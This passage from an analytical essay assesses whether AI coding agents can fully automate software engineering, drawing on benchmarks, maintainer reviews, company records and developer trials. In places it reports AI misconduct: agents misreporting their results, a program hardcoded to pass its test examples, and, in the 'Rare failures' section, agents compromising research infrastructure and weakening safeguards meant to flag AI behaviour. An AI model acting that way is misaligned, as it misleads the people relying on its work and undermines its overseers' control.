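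Even so, the averages give some information about individual tasks. If Codex had a 65% chance of passing the checks on every task, chance alone would give its pass rate a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The actual standard deviation was 2.0 points, and it ranged from 0.7 to 1.6 for the four other combinations that passed most of the checks. Many tasks must therefore have had nearly the same result each time. The original developers' changes passed every check, so the tasks were possible, although the checks may have rejected some valid alternatives.

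### Fixed tasks, automatic grading and few runs

The size of each group depends on which tasks researchers choose. METR's figures for GPT-5 come from tasks near the limit of what it could do, where inconsistency should be most common. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* selected hard tasks, which enlarges the "never" group. Neither set of tasks is a random sample of what engineers do, so the results can't show what share of that work falls in each group.

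Every run also starts with the same instructions and a fresh copy of the code. An agent can't learn from its earlier attempts and doesn't have to maintain code it designed badly, and nobody changes the requirements during a run. These experiments can therefore show that an agent repeats a mistake, but not whether it would stop after a colleague explained the problem.

Programs do nearly all the grading, which leaves out work that only a person can judge. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* used a language model for some checks, but these made up less than 1% of the total weight. A small "never" group would therefore be only weak evidence against the new-capabilities view, as is fast progress on benchmarks.

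Three to ten runs are enough to reveal a large "sometimes" group but not to measure rare successes or rare failures. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used 52 runs for each pairing it tested and measured quality on a continuous scale instead of pass or fail. But it used only one task, so it can't show how common each pattern is. Measuring both well would take many runs on many tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that even detecting a one-point difference between two agents' average scores on SWE-bench Verified takes about 36 runs of the whole benchmark for each agent.

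Repeated runs of today's models also can't show whether the "never" group will shrink with more of the same training. Comparing models gives a hint, since the group ranges from 96 tasks for Grok 4.6 to 53 for Claude Opus 5.5. But different companies made these models, and they don't publish enough about their training to show whether the stronger models had more of the same training or a new kind.

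## Tests of judgment, code quality and maintenance

Repeated runs can show that an agent makes the same mistake every time, but mostly on work that a program can grade. Researchers need people to grade judgment, and they need cases the agent never saw to check whether finished software does its job. These tests are slow and expensive, so they are usually small, and few of them repeat a task. Comparing newer models with older ones often gives the best clue to whether a weakness will last.

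### Designing evaluations and grading arguments

Designing an evaluation of AI systems takes some of the same judgment as designing software. Someone has to decide what is worth building and foresee how it could go wrong, and no program can check the decision. In the test mentioned earlier from Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 report, METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. But Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

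These two results seem to conflict, probably because the bar is a minimum standard, which a design can meet without being one that METR would use. Either way, the models improved within a year, which is better evidence for the reliability view than for a fixed inability. But two verbal grades don't show how fast the models are improving. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) points out that METR has only a few judgment tasks, which makes progress on them hard to predict.

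METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. The task was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, one of five that METR (2026) used to test Opus 5.5 before its release. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes the task's data, which are 951 critiques of texts on subjects such as ethics, politics and AI safety. People rated each critique on several scales, including how well it succeeds and whether its claims are true. Careful readers can often agree on whether an objection defeats a particular argument, even when the larger question, such as whether people have free will, has no answer they can look up.

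One text in the collection contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection is wrong, though it sounds reasonable, because the premise is only about what someone believes. If there is a hidden moral claim, it is in the second premise. Three human raters gave the critique an overall score between 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness.

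Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. When the prompt included worked examples, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these mistakes, but not all. Part of the weakness therefore comes from how people use the models rather than from what the models can do.

The researchers score a model on every pair of critiques of the same text. The model's error on a pair is zero if it ranks the two in the same order as the human rater, and otherwise is the difference between the two human ratings. Suppose a person rated three critiques 1.0, 0.6 and 0. A model that swaps the top two has an error of 0.4 on one of the three pairs, for an average of 0.13. A model that reverses the whole order has errors of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, for an average of 0.67.

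Generally more capable models also did better at this task, so ordinary progress seems to improve this kind of judgment. But letting a model reason before answering usually didn't help, so the skill that reasoning models gained on checkable tasks apparently didn't carry over to philosophy. The study tested models from 2025, and newer ones may differ.

Some of the human advantage may come from the raters knowing one another's standards. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the raters discussed their largest disagreements and could revise their scores. They still disagreed on some details. Four of them gave a critique of an argument about voting systems similar overall scores, from 0.27 to 0.35, but their scores for its strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94.

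METR (2026) found similar weaknesses in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when it tested the model before release in June 2026. On 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. The misreadings look like a reliability problem because they were only occasional. One research task isn't enough to tell whether the poor choices were too.

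In September, METR (2026) judged a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, a limited version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

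### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on the jobs its staff do, which include designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round gave six models 11 such tasks. People graded the results against the checklist Epoch would use for an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

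In November, Hong reported results for six models, including their successors. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, Claude Fable 5.2 met about half of the requirements its predecessor had missed, while GPT-6.2 Astra did not improve on its predecessor. The two models have roughly the same score on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, so the index would not have predicted the 17-point gap between them.

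A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model is two-thirds of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues suspect that models meet the easier requirements first. For example, they can suggest promising research directions but struggle to turn them into experiments that someone could run. Epoch would also have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it, so a person still has to find and fix the mistakes.

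One of the failures would be serious in an unattended engineer. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, though its own setup had caused them. An engineer who made this mistake while testing a program would report faults in working software.

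In November, models also tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to pick out the most important findings. They preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a problem for the plan to have agents review one another's work, because a reviewer has to recognize better work to ask for it. A company could still rely on tests for the parts of the work that a program can check.

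Epoch's headline result partly reflects how it chooses tasks. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. If Epoch removes every task they master, models will never meet the standard on the tasks that remain. Chart-making is an example of work moving from human staff to AI without an obvious breakthrough, but succeeding on the first try most of the time is not reliable enough for full automation.

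Averages also don't show whether a model misses the same requirements on every attempt. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that involves judgment or picking up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 was given many samples of Epoch's graphics but still drew a chart cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer drew a simple one.

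The weakest results come from a test of invention. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to find a new machine-learning technique as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The human technique improves a model by having it learn from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved at most 15% of the human technique's improvement. This is evidence that agents cannot yet do every part of AI research. It matters less for software engineering, because engineers rarely have to invent a technique that nobody has published. The test also compared the agents with only one human technique, and if that technique was unusually good, the agents would look worse than they would against a typical one.

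### Code that passes its tests but not a review

Coding benchmarks usually test only whether a change works. Before accepting a change, project maintainers also want it to fit the existing code, follow the project's conventions and include its own tests. METR has twice measured the difference between these two standards.

In its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave agents from early 2025 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that did what the task asked but that the projects could not use as it stood, because of problems such as missing tests, poor formatting and low general quality. METR reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and found none ready to merge into a project's main code. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix each one. For changes that passed the original developers' tests, the average was 26 minutes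 and the minimum was 15.

The sample had only 15 changes, so zero acceptances is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 18%. If every change needs at least 15 minutes of repair by a person, an agent can save work but can't work alone. The repair times also suggest that the agents had done much of the job and left problems that a person could fix fairly quickly.

The second study was larger. The Decoder reports that four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects: scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; Sphinx, which produces documentation; and pytest, a testing tool. All the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. METR (2026) found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. LeadDev puts the share between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.

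Maintainers don't always agree about what to accept, so the researchers mixed human-written changes with the agents' work and used them to adjust the results. For example, if maintainers accepted 80% of the human changes and 40% of an agent's, the agent's adjusted rate would be 50%. According to daily.dev, maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the agents' test scores. The maintainers' stated reasons for rejecting changes were poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failure to do what the task required.

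These reasons call for different remedies. An agent can find damage to unrelated code by running more of the project's tests, and better tests can show that a fix doesn't work. Both remedies are better checks, as people who hold the reliability view expect. Poor quality is harder to catch automatically. A project can write down some of its conventions, and programs can enforce formatting rules, but it takes judgment to tell whether a change will make later work harder.

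METR says its results do not show a fundamental limit, because the agents had no chance to respond to feedback as a human developer would. A programmer makes the same point on the blog emptysqua.re, asking how often maintainers accept anyone's changes on the first try. The human-written changes may have set an unfairly high standard. If they were the versions the projects finally accepted, many had already been through review, while the agents' changes were first drafts.

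Under full automation, however, no person would give the feedback. Another agent would have to notice what the maintainers noticed and send the change back. METR's study doesn't test whether agents can do this. Epoch AI found that models showed weak judgment when assessing their own output, which suggests that it may be difficult, although reviewing a small code change is a narrower task than assessing a research article.

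Tests can also be too strict. In a discussion of flaws in coding benchmarks, OpenAI notes that tests written for one particular change may reject a valid solution because it differs from the original developer's. Some changes that failed the tests in METR's study might therefore have satisfied a maintainer. Benchmark scores are affected by both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected solutions, so correcting for only one would give a misleading figure.

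The most important question for the two views is whether the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions is closing. METR's data from agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025 suggest that code quality as judged by maintainers may be improving more slowly than test scores, but this is one of the study's weaker findings. If it is right, the gap has widened even though agents have improved by both standards. That would fit the idea that judgment is developing slowly, but it would also fit the new-capabilities view if progress later stopped. The newest agents in the study are about a year old, so it can't show whether progress has continued or stopped since.

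### Software that works only on the examples given

An agent can also build something that passes every check the agent knows about but fails nearly all others. Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026) describes a benchmark that researchers at three Chinese institutions, including Renmin University, released in October 2026. In its 25 tasks, a coding agent must build another AI agent from scratch (ten tasks), change an existing one (ten) or improve one that already works (five).

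When the task is to build or change software, the coding agent receives a description of what it should do and two examples. The agent can test its work on the examples any number of times. The researchers then freeze the result and run it on six new cases.

In 11 attempts to build an agent from scratch, the software scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the new cases. The average on the new cases for all 50 attempts in the main building test was 11.2, so a high score on the examples did not predict a higher score on the new cases. Twenty of the 50 scored zero.

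In one attempt, the model Qwen3.6 built a program to answer questions about databases. The program was 2,073 lines long and by the end scored 96 on the two examples, but it worked by recognizing their phrases and running queries prepared for them. It failed all six new cases. In five, it stopped almost immediately because it did not recognize the type of request, and in the sixth, it tried to use a table that didn't exist.

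The finished program will fail the same way every time it runs, because the shortcut is part of its code. It is less clear whether the coding agent would take the same shortcut on every attempt. The case also doesn't show that Qwen3.6 couldn't write a general program. The model may have optimized for the score on the examples, as models do when they write code that just returns the values a test expects. An agent that writes its own extra tests would discover the problem, and training can encourage this. After Surge AI's training, for instance, Kimi K2.7 Code made its own compressed files to test a decompression program.

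Many of the programs failed in simpler ways. Of 270 runs on new cases that left usable records, 157 (58%) failed basic validity checks, mostly because the program crashed or ran out of time. In another task, the software passed its first checks even though four of the five categories of information it was supposed to produce were empty. In 6 of 42 final reports, the coding agents stated results that contradicted their own records.

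These results probably don't describe the strongest coding agents. The researchers tested five models in OpenAI's Codex harness. The best, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 19.1, so models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were probably not among them. A much higher score from those models would suggest that ordinary progress reduces this kind of failure. Two examples are also very few, and more would make shortcuts harder to take. But a person has to supply the examples, and an engineer given the same written description would be expected to build software that handles more than two cases.

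### Maintaining code over many changes

When engineers maintain software, each change depends on the quality of the ones before. Benchmarks that start every task from a fresh copy of the code can't test how an agent copes with its own earlier decisions.

AgentSWE includes the first step of this work, in which an agent changes existing software. Of 33 attempts that produced a result, 28 left some of the requested features missing, incomplete or not working properly. Such failures could add up over several changes. In the SWE-NFI study, discussed earlier, about 65% of Codex's valid outputs passed the behavior checks. If Codex had that chance of passing on every change, and nobody checked the results, it would make five changes in a row without breaking anything about 12% of the time.

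That calculation assumes that the fifth change is no harder than the first. If poor design makes each change harder than the last, the agent will do worse than calculated. An agent with a constant 90% chance of getting each change right gets ten in a row right about 35% of the time. If its chance starts at 90% but falls by three percentage points with every change, it gets all ten right only 6% of the time. Both agents would score 90% on a benchmark of single changes.

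In SlopCodeBench, which Dex Horthy cites as evidence of such decay, an agent extends the same code over many rounds. A falling success rate would not by itself show decay, because later requests may be harder or the agent may be struggling with a longer prompt. To isolate the effect of bad design, researchers would have to give the same late request to two copies of an agent, one working on the code from earlier rounds and the other on a well-maintained program that does the same things.

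Decay of this kind would affect every later run, since each starts from the same poor code. A company could reverse it by having agents spend part of their time restructuring code, as human teams do, but the agents would have to recognize which parts need the work. Maintainers use the same judgment when they reject a change that passes its tests.

Agents may not need code that people find easy to maintain. The programmer at emptysqua.re suggests that developers divide software into separate parts partly because human minds can't hold a whole system at once. A future AI system might not need such divisions, and software could become so cheap that companies would discard and rebuild it. Reviewers who mark agents down for untidy code would then be measuring something that no longer matters, and it would be better to test whether agents can still make the next change correctly.

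Rebuilding works only if someone knows everything the old program did. A company that replaced its billing software would lose an odd rounding rule that a customer's accountants depend on, unless a test or a document recorded it. Old programs contain many such rules, and some exist only in the code. An agent rebuilding the software therefore has to read the untidy old code closely enough to tell which oddities are mistakes and which ones somebody needs.

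## Records of agents at work inside AI companies

In the tests described so far, researchers chose the agents' tasks. AI companies also have records of agents doing real work for their own staff, on private code, with colleagues who answer questions and change their minds. OpenAI published two accounts of such work in 2026, both with the main title *Research acceleration*, the first in September and the second on November 18. Both are about AI research, but OpenAI counts anyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure, so some of the work is ordinary software engineering.

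### How OpenAI judges success

Unlike benchmark tasks, researchers' requests to agents usually don't come with tests. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to judge how each task turned out. The company grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. But in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group, a person corrected or redirected the agent at least once before it finished. Full automation depends on how many tasks agents can finish without such help. For example, if agents succeeded at 60% of these tasks but needed help with half of those successes, they would have finished only 30% of the tasks alone.

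OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The interventions show how extensive that human direction can be.

A count of interventions doesn't show why people stepped in. A researcher may point out a bug that the agent would have found on its own ten minutes later, and counting that makes agents look more dependent than they are. She may supply a fact that nobody wrote down, the kind of knowledge Yang thinks agents lack. Or she may have changed her mind about what she wanted, which isn't a failure by the agent.

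Leaving out uncertain outcomes can shift the success rate in either direction. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The classifier can also be wrong. If it misjudged one task in ten, a perfect agent would score 90%. Records like these can show a rise from 23% to 46%, but they are too imprecise to establish whether an agent has reached 99%.

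### How the choice of tasks affects the trend

The November report counts only tasks that agents finished without help. From March to October, the figure rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and, according to EconoTimes, from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI had updated its method for this comparison and cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

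Such a change could produce the whole rise. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy two-to-four-hour tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never improve. If easy tasks make up 26% of what researchers delegate, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more easy tasks, so that these make up 72% of the total, the rate rises to 46%.

When agents improve, people may trust them with harder work, which lowers the success rate and hides some of the progress. OpenAI wrote in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time. Grouping tasks by length removes part of this effect, but tasks of the same length can still differ greatly in difficulty. A company could get a clearer trend by giving October's agents the requests that its researchers made in March, together with the code as it stood then.

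Success rates on delegated tasks leave out the work that nobody delegates. If researchers gave agents 40% of their work and the agents finished 46% of it alone, agents would be doing 18% of the total unaided. Anthropic has published a measure that covers all work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to put it into use. This standard is less demanding than OpenAI's because a person still supervises. The figure also depends partly on Claude's own ratings.

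Records of how much people use agents are easier to collect than records of success, but they are less informative. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used about $600 of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. OpenAI says that more expensive models and changes in how agents behave may account for part of the increase. Each day, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher. This figure measures how long agents run, not how much useful research they produce, as The Rundown AI points out about an earlier version of it. It does suggest that people can't be watching closely, since a researcher who spent a whole eight-hour day on supervision would have about ten minutes for each hour that an agent ran.

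OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access. That is somewhat less than halfway to the AI Futures Project's "Automated Coder" milestone, at which a company would rather lose all its software engineers than its agents. However, the question was hypothetical and wasn't limited to software engineers.

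### Uneven results on different kinds of work

Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI estimated that between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for model inference and serving. This code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users, often across many chips. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, summarizes the results by saying that agents stumble on core software engineering.

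The contrast is surprising because a program can check a lot of inference code by comparing its output with an older version's and measuring its speed. If agents did well wherever checking is easy, they should do well here. Deciding whether a training run has a problem seems to need more judgment, yet agents did much better at it. This may be partly because many runs are healthy. If nine runs in ten have no problem, an agent that always reports no problem will be right 90% of the time, so the high rate doesn't show that agents are good at finding faults.

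These figures count against the simplest form of the reliability view, in which an agent has one failure rate per hour of work and only has to lower it. Agents fail at different rates on different kinds of work. But a 25% success rate isn't evidence that agents lack an ability. Agents might finish every inference task one time in four, like agent B in the earlier example, or always finish a quarter of the tasks and never the rest, like agent A. Staff rarely give an agent the same task many times, so the records don't show which is true. A better test of the two views would be whether the low success rates rise as quickly as the high ones. The 79% and 25% cover a single eleven-week period, so they don't show a trend.

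OpenAI employees also say that agents excel at fixing problems with the company's internal research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours for researchers who needed this help, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where researchers went instead. Agents could not have learned this private infrastructure from public code, so they must be getting much of what they need from the company's own files. This weakens the argument that agents need a new ability to learn on the job, at least for knowledge that someone has written down.

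Agents seem to contribute less to deciding what to work on. In September, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced. This is weak evidence, since a good decision may take one sentence while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. The interviews in the November report are more informative. Researchers criticized agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with a sample of the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. If the researchers are right, agents began contributing to this kind of work between two models released within months of each other. But "helped generate" could describe anything from a passing suggestion to the central idea.

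### Naam's comparison with benchmark forecasts

Naam uses records like these to argue that influential forecasts are badly wrong. He found that time horizons based on models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizons and 41 times as long as Google's, at 80% success. For the original AI 2027 scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114. Naam thinks benchmarks favor tidy tasks because a program has to be able to mark each one right or wrong.

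METR's formula gives a rough check on the OpenAI half of this comparison. The bottom two rows of the table come from fitting METR's curve to each month's two success rates, assuming every task had the length in the middle of its group.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
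| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

*Horizons calculated from OpenAI's success rates.*

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is still fast but slower than the 3.6-month doubling METR found on its own tasks. The 80% horizon hardly moved, as the middle position predicts. This agrees with Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

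However, the 80% horizon depends on extending a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the October success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes. Success rates on short tasks would give a much better estimate of it.

In an addendum, Naam takes up three objections. One is that ECI may not be the right measure, because converting an index of many benchmarks into a time horizon adds a step that could go wrong. The size of the gap does depend on the estimate used. For the most advanced models as of September 1, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure rather than 33 times. METR's own results suggest an 80% horizon of about five hours for the best public models, as estimated earlier, but that is still 25 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. The use of ECI therefore explains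 little of the 33-fold gap, though it may explain much of the 133-fold one.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. Closing a 33-fold gap would require its agents' time horizon to be five doublings longer, a lead of about 18 months at METR's pace. A lead that large is hard to believe, because the leading public models of OpenAI and Anthropic roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. A smaller lead is quite possible, but Naam says he has little evidence to test for one, because Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. He calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

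The objection about impossible tasks is more serious, because a research request can fail when the idea behind it was wrong and no agent or person could have made it work. If a fifth of the tasks in each group were impossible and the calculation left them out, the 80% horizon in the table would be 19 minutes in March and 44 minutes in October. It would have more than doubled in seven months, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about 12-fold. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true share, but a fixed number of impossible tasks makes Naam's gap look larger, and the growth look slower, than they are.

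People don't do well by this standard either. Extending the curve for METR's human testers in the same way gives them an 80% horizon of about 7 minutes. A 12-minute horizon in real work therefore doesn't prove that agents lack something engineers have. To find out, a company would have to apply the same classifier to tasks it gave to people.

Even after these corrections, a gap of roughly ten times or more remains between benchmarks and OpenAI's records. This doesn't necessarily favor either view, because a constant gap would only delay automation. If agents at work can always finish tasks a tenth as long as those they can finish in benchmarks, they will reach any given task length about a year later at METR's pace. If the gap keeps growing, as Naam says it does, that would be a much bigger problem for the reliability view.

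### Google's findings and METR's assessment of Anthropic

Google's figures in Naam's comparison come from its documents on the model Gemini 4 Argon. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly sped up AI research and development inside Google from end to end, and that some components are becoming automated but people remain involved. Brooks's argument explains how both can be true, since the work people still do limits how much the whole process can speed up.

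At Anthropic, METR found a larger effect, though by a different measure. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. They used Anthropic's version of ECI to measure how quickly its models were improving. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

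METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, agents would be helping to produce better agents, which supports the part of the reliability view that depends on steady progress.

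The speed-up is much weaker evidence of whether agents can work alone. It was measured in scores on well-specified tasks, so it may not extend to work with unclear goals. A company could also double its pace with agents that need constant correction, as long as correcting them takes less time than doing the work. OpenAI's counts of unaided successes are more useful for judging whether agents can work alone, even though METR's study had the advantage of coming from outsiders.

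Readers also can't check most of the reasoning because of the redactions. According to METR, Anthropic said these were aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose when its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see from the table where the gaps are, but if they doubt METR's interpretation, they can't test another one against the redacted evidence.

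### Rare failures in real systems

Unlike these records, benchmarks let researchers give every model the same tasks, repeat each task and confirm that a correct solution exists. Other people can also rerun the test. But most benchmarks run in isolation from any system that matters, so the worst an agent can do is score zero, whereas a single failure inside a company can stop other people's work.

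On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to train models after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In October, the company reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

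Such events would barely change a success rate. If one session in 100,000 ended this way, the rate would fall by a thousandth of a percentage point. The classifier might even count that session as a success if the agent finished what the researcher had asked for. To a company deciding whether to stop supervising its agents, one such shutdown could matter more than thousands of ordinary failures that someone fixes the next morning.

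## Field trials and surveys on the cost of checking agents' work

Whether a company can stop checking its agents' work depends on how often the agents succeed, how long a check takes and how much damage a missed failure does.

### Two thresholds

Suppose a task would take an engineer W hours. She can give it to an agent instead and spend R hours writing the instructions and reviewing the result. If her review catches every failure, and she does the task herself whenever the agent fails, delegating costs on average

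R + (1 − p) × W

where p is the agent's chance of success. This is less than W when

p > R/W

For a four-hour task that takes an hour to instruct and review, the agent has to succeed only 25% of the time.

Without a review, a failure goes unnoticed and later costs D hours, for example in repairs and lost data. Leaving out the few minutes it takes to write the request, delegating now costs (1 − p) × D on average, which is less than W when

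p > 1 − W/D

If an undetected failure wastes 200 hours, the agent has to succeed 98% of the time on the same four-hour task. This matches the minimum that a METR researcher suggested for some tasks, but the exact match depends on the choice of 200 hours.

Both thresholds compare delegating with doing the task by hand. An engineer who already delegates and reviews has a different decision to make, which is whether to drop the review. If the review alone takes V hours, dropping it pays when

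p > 1 − V/(D − W)

With 45 minutes of review, this comes to 99.6%. At 98%, an unreviewed agent only breaks even with an engineer working by hand, while a reviewed agent takes about 1.1 hours of her time on the four-hour task.

| Cost of an undetected failure | Success rate needed to beat working by hand | Success rate needed to drop the review |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50% | 81% |
| 40 hours | 90% | 97.9% |
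| 200 hours | 98% | 99.6% |
| 4,000 hours | 99.9% | 99.98% |

*For a four-hour task with 45 minutes of review.*

A 27-hour time horizon implies a success rate of roughly 80–90% on four-hour benchmark tasks, depending on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. That is far higher than agents need to be useful when people review their work, but too low to drop the review unless failures do little damage. Companies can therefore have good reason to use agents heavily and still check everything they produce.

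Real reviews miss things. If a review catches only a share c of failures, delegating pays when

p > 1 − (W − R) / (cW + (1 − c)D)

With D at 200 hours, a review that catches 99% of failures raises the first threshold from 25% to 50%, and one that catches 90% raises it to 87%. A hurried review can therefore lose more time than it saves. Tests are no substitute for review, because maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the changes that passed them.

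### METR's trials with developers

To use these formulas, a company has to know how long its engineers spend instructing agents and checking their output. METR measured the total time developers took with and without AI in two randomized trials.

The first trial is now mainly of historical interest. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each one. Developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

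Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Checking alone doesn't explain the slowdown, because tasks would still have taken roughly 8% longer without that time. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes, including the AI's unreliability and its failure to use unwritten knowledge of the project. People who think automation needs new capabilities point to gaps like the second. The trial was too small to separate the effects of these two causes.

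METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it the following February. In this trial, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

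Both later intervals include zero, so the raw results don't establish a speedup. But METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than these figures suggest. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put others off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

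Holding back a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has seven four-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time, and three like the ones that participant avoided. AI cuts the total time for all ten from 88 hours to about 31, a saving of 65%. If the developer submits only the first seven, the measured saving is 10%.

Developers also found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls this kind of trial "now unreliable". It is considering several other designs, each with a drawback. For example, assigning AI access by developer instead of by task would stop people from holding back tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part.

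Even a perfect version of this trial would not show how close agents are to full automation, because an experienced person was in charge of every task and the trial measured how much of that person's time AI saved. An agent could make a developer three times as fast and still fail badly when working alone. A trial of two-hour tasks also would not detect a design that causes trouble a year later.

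### A company that doubled its output

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a software company for 28 months and observed some of how checking changed as agents wrote more of the code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer per month. The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers and compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI.

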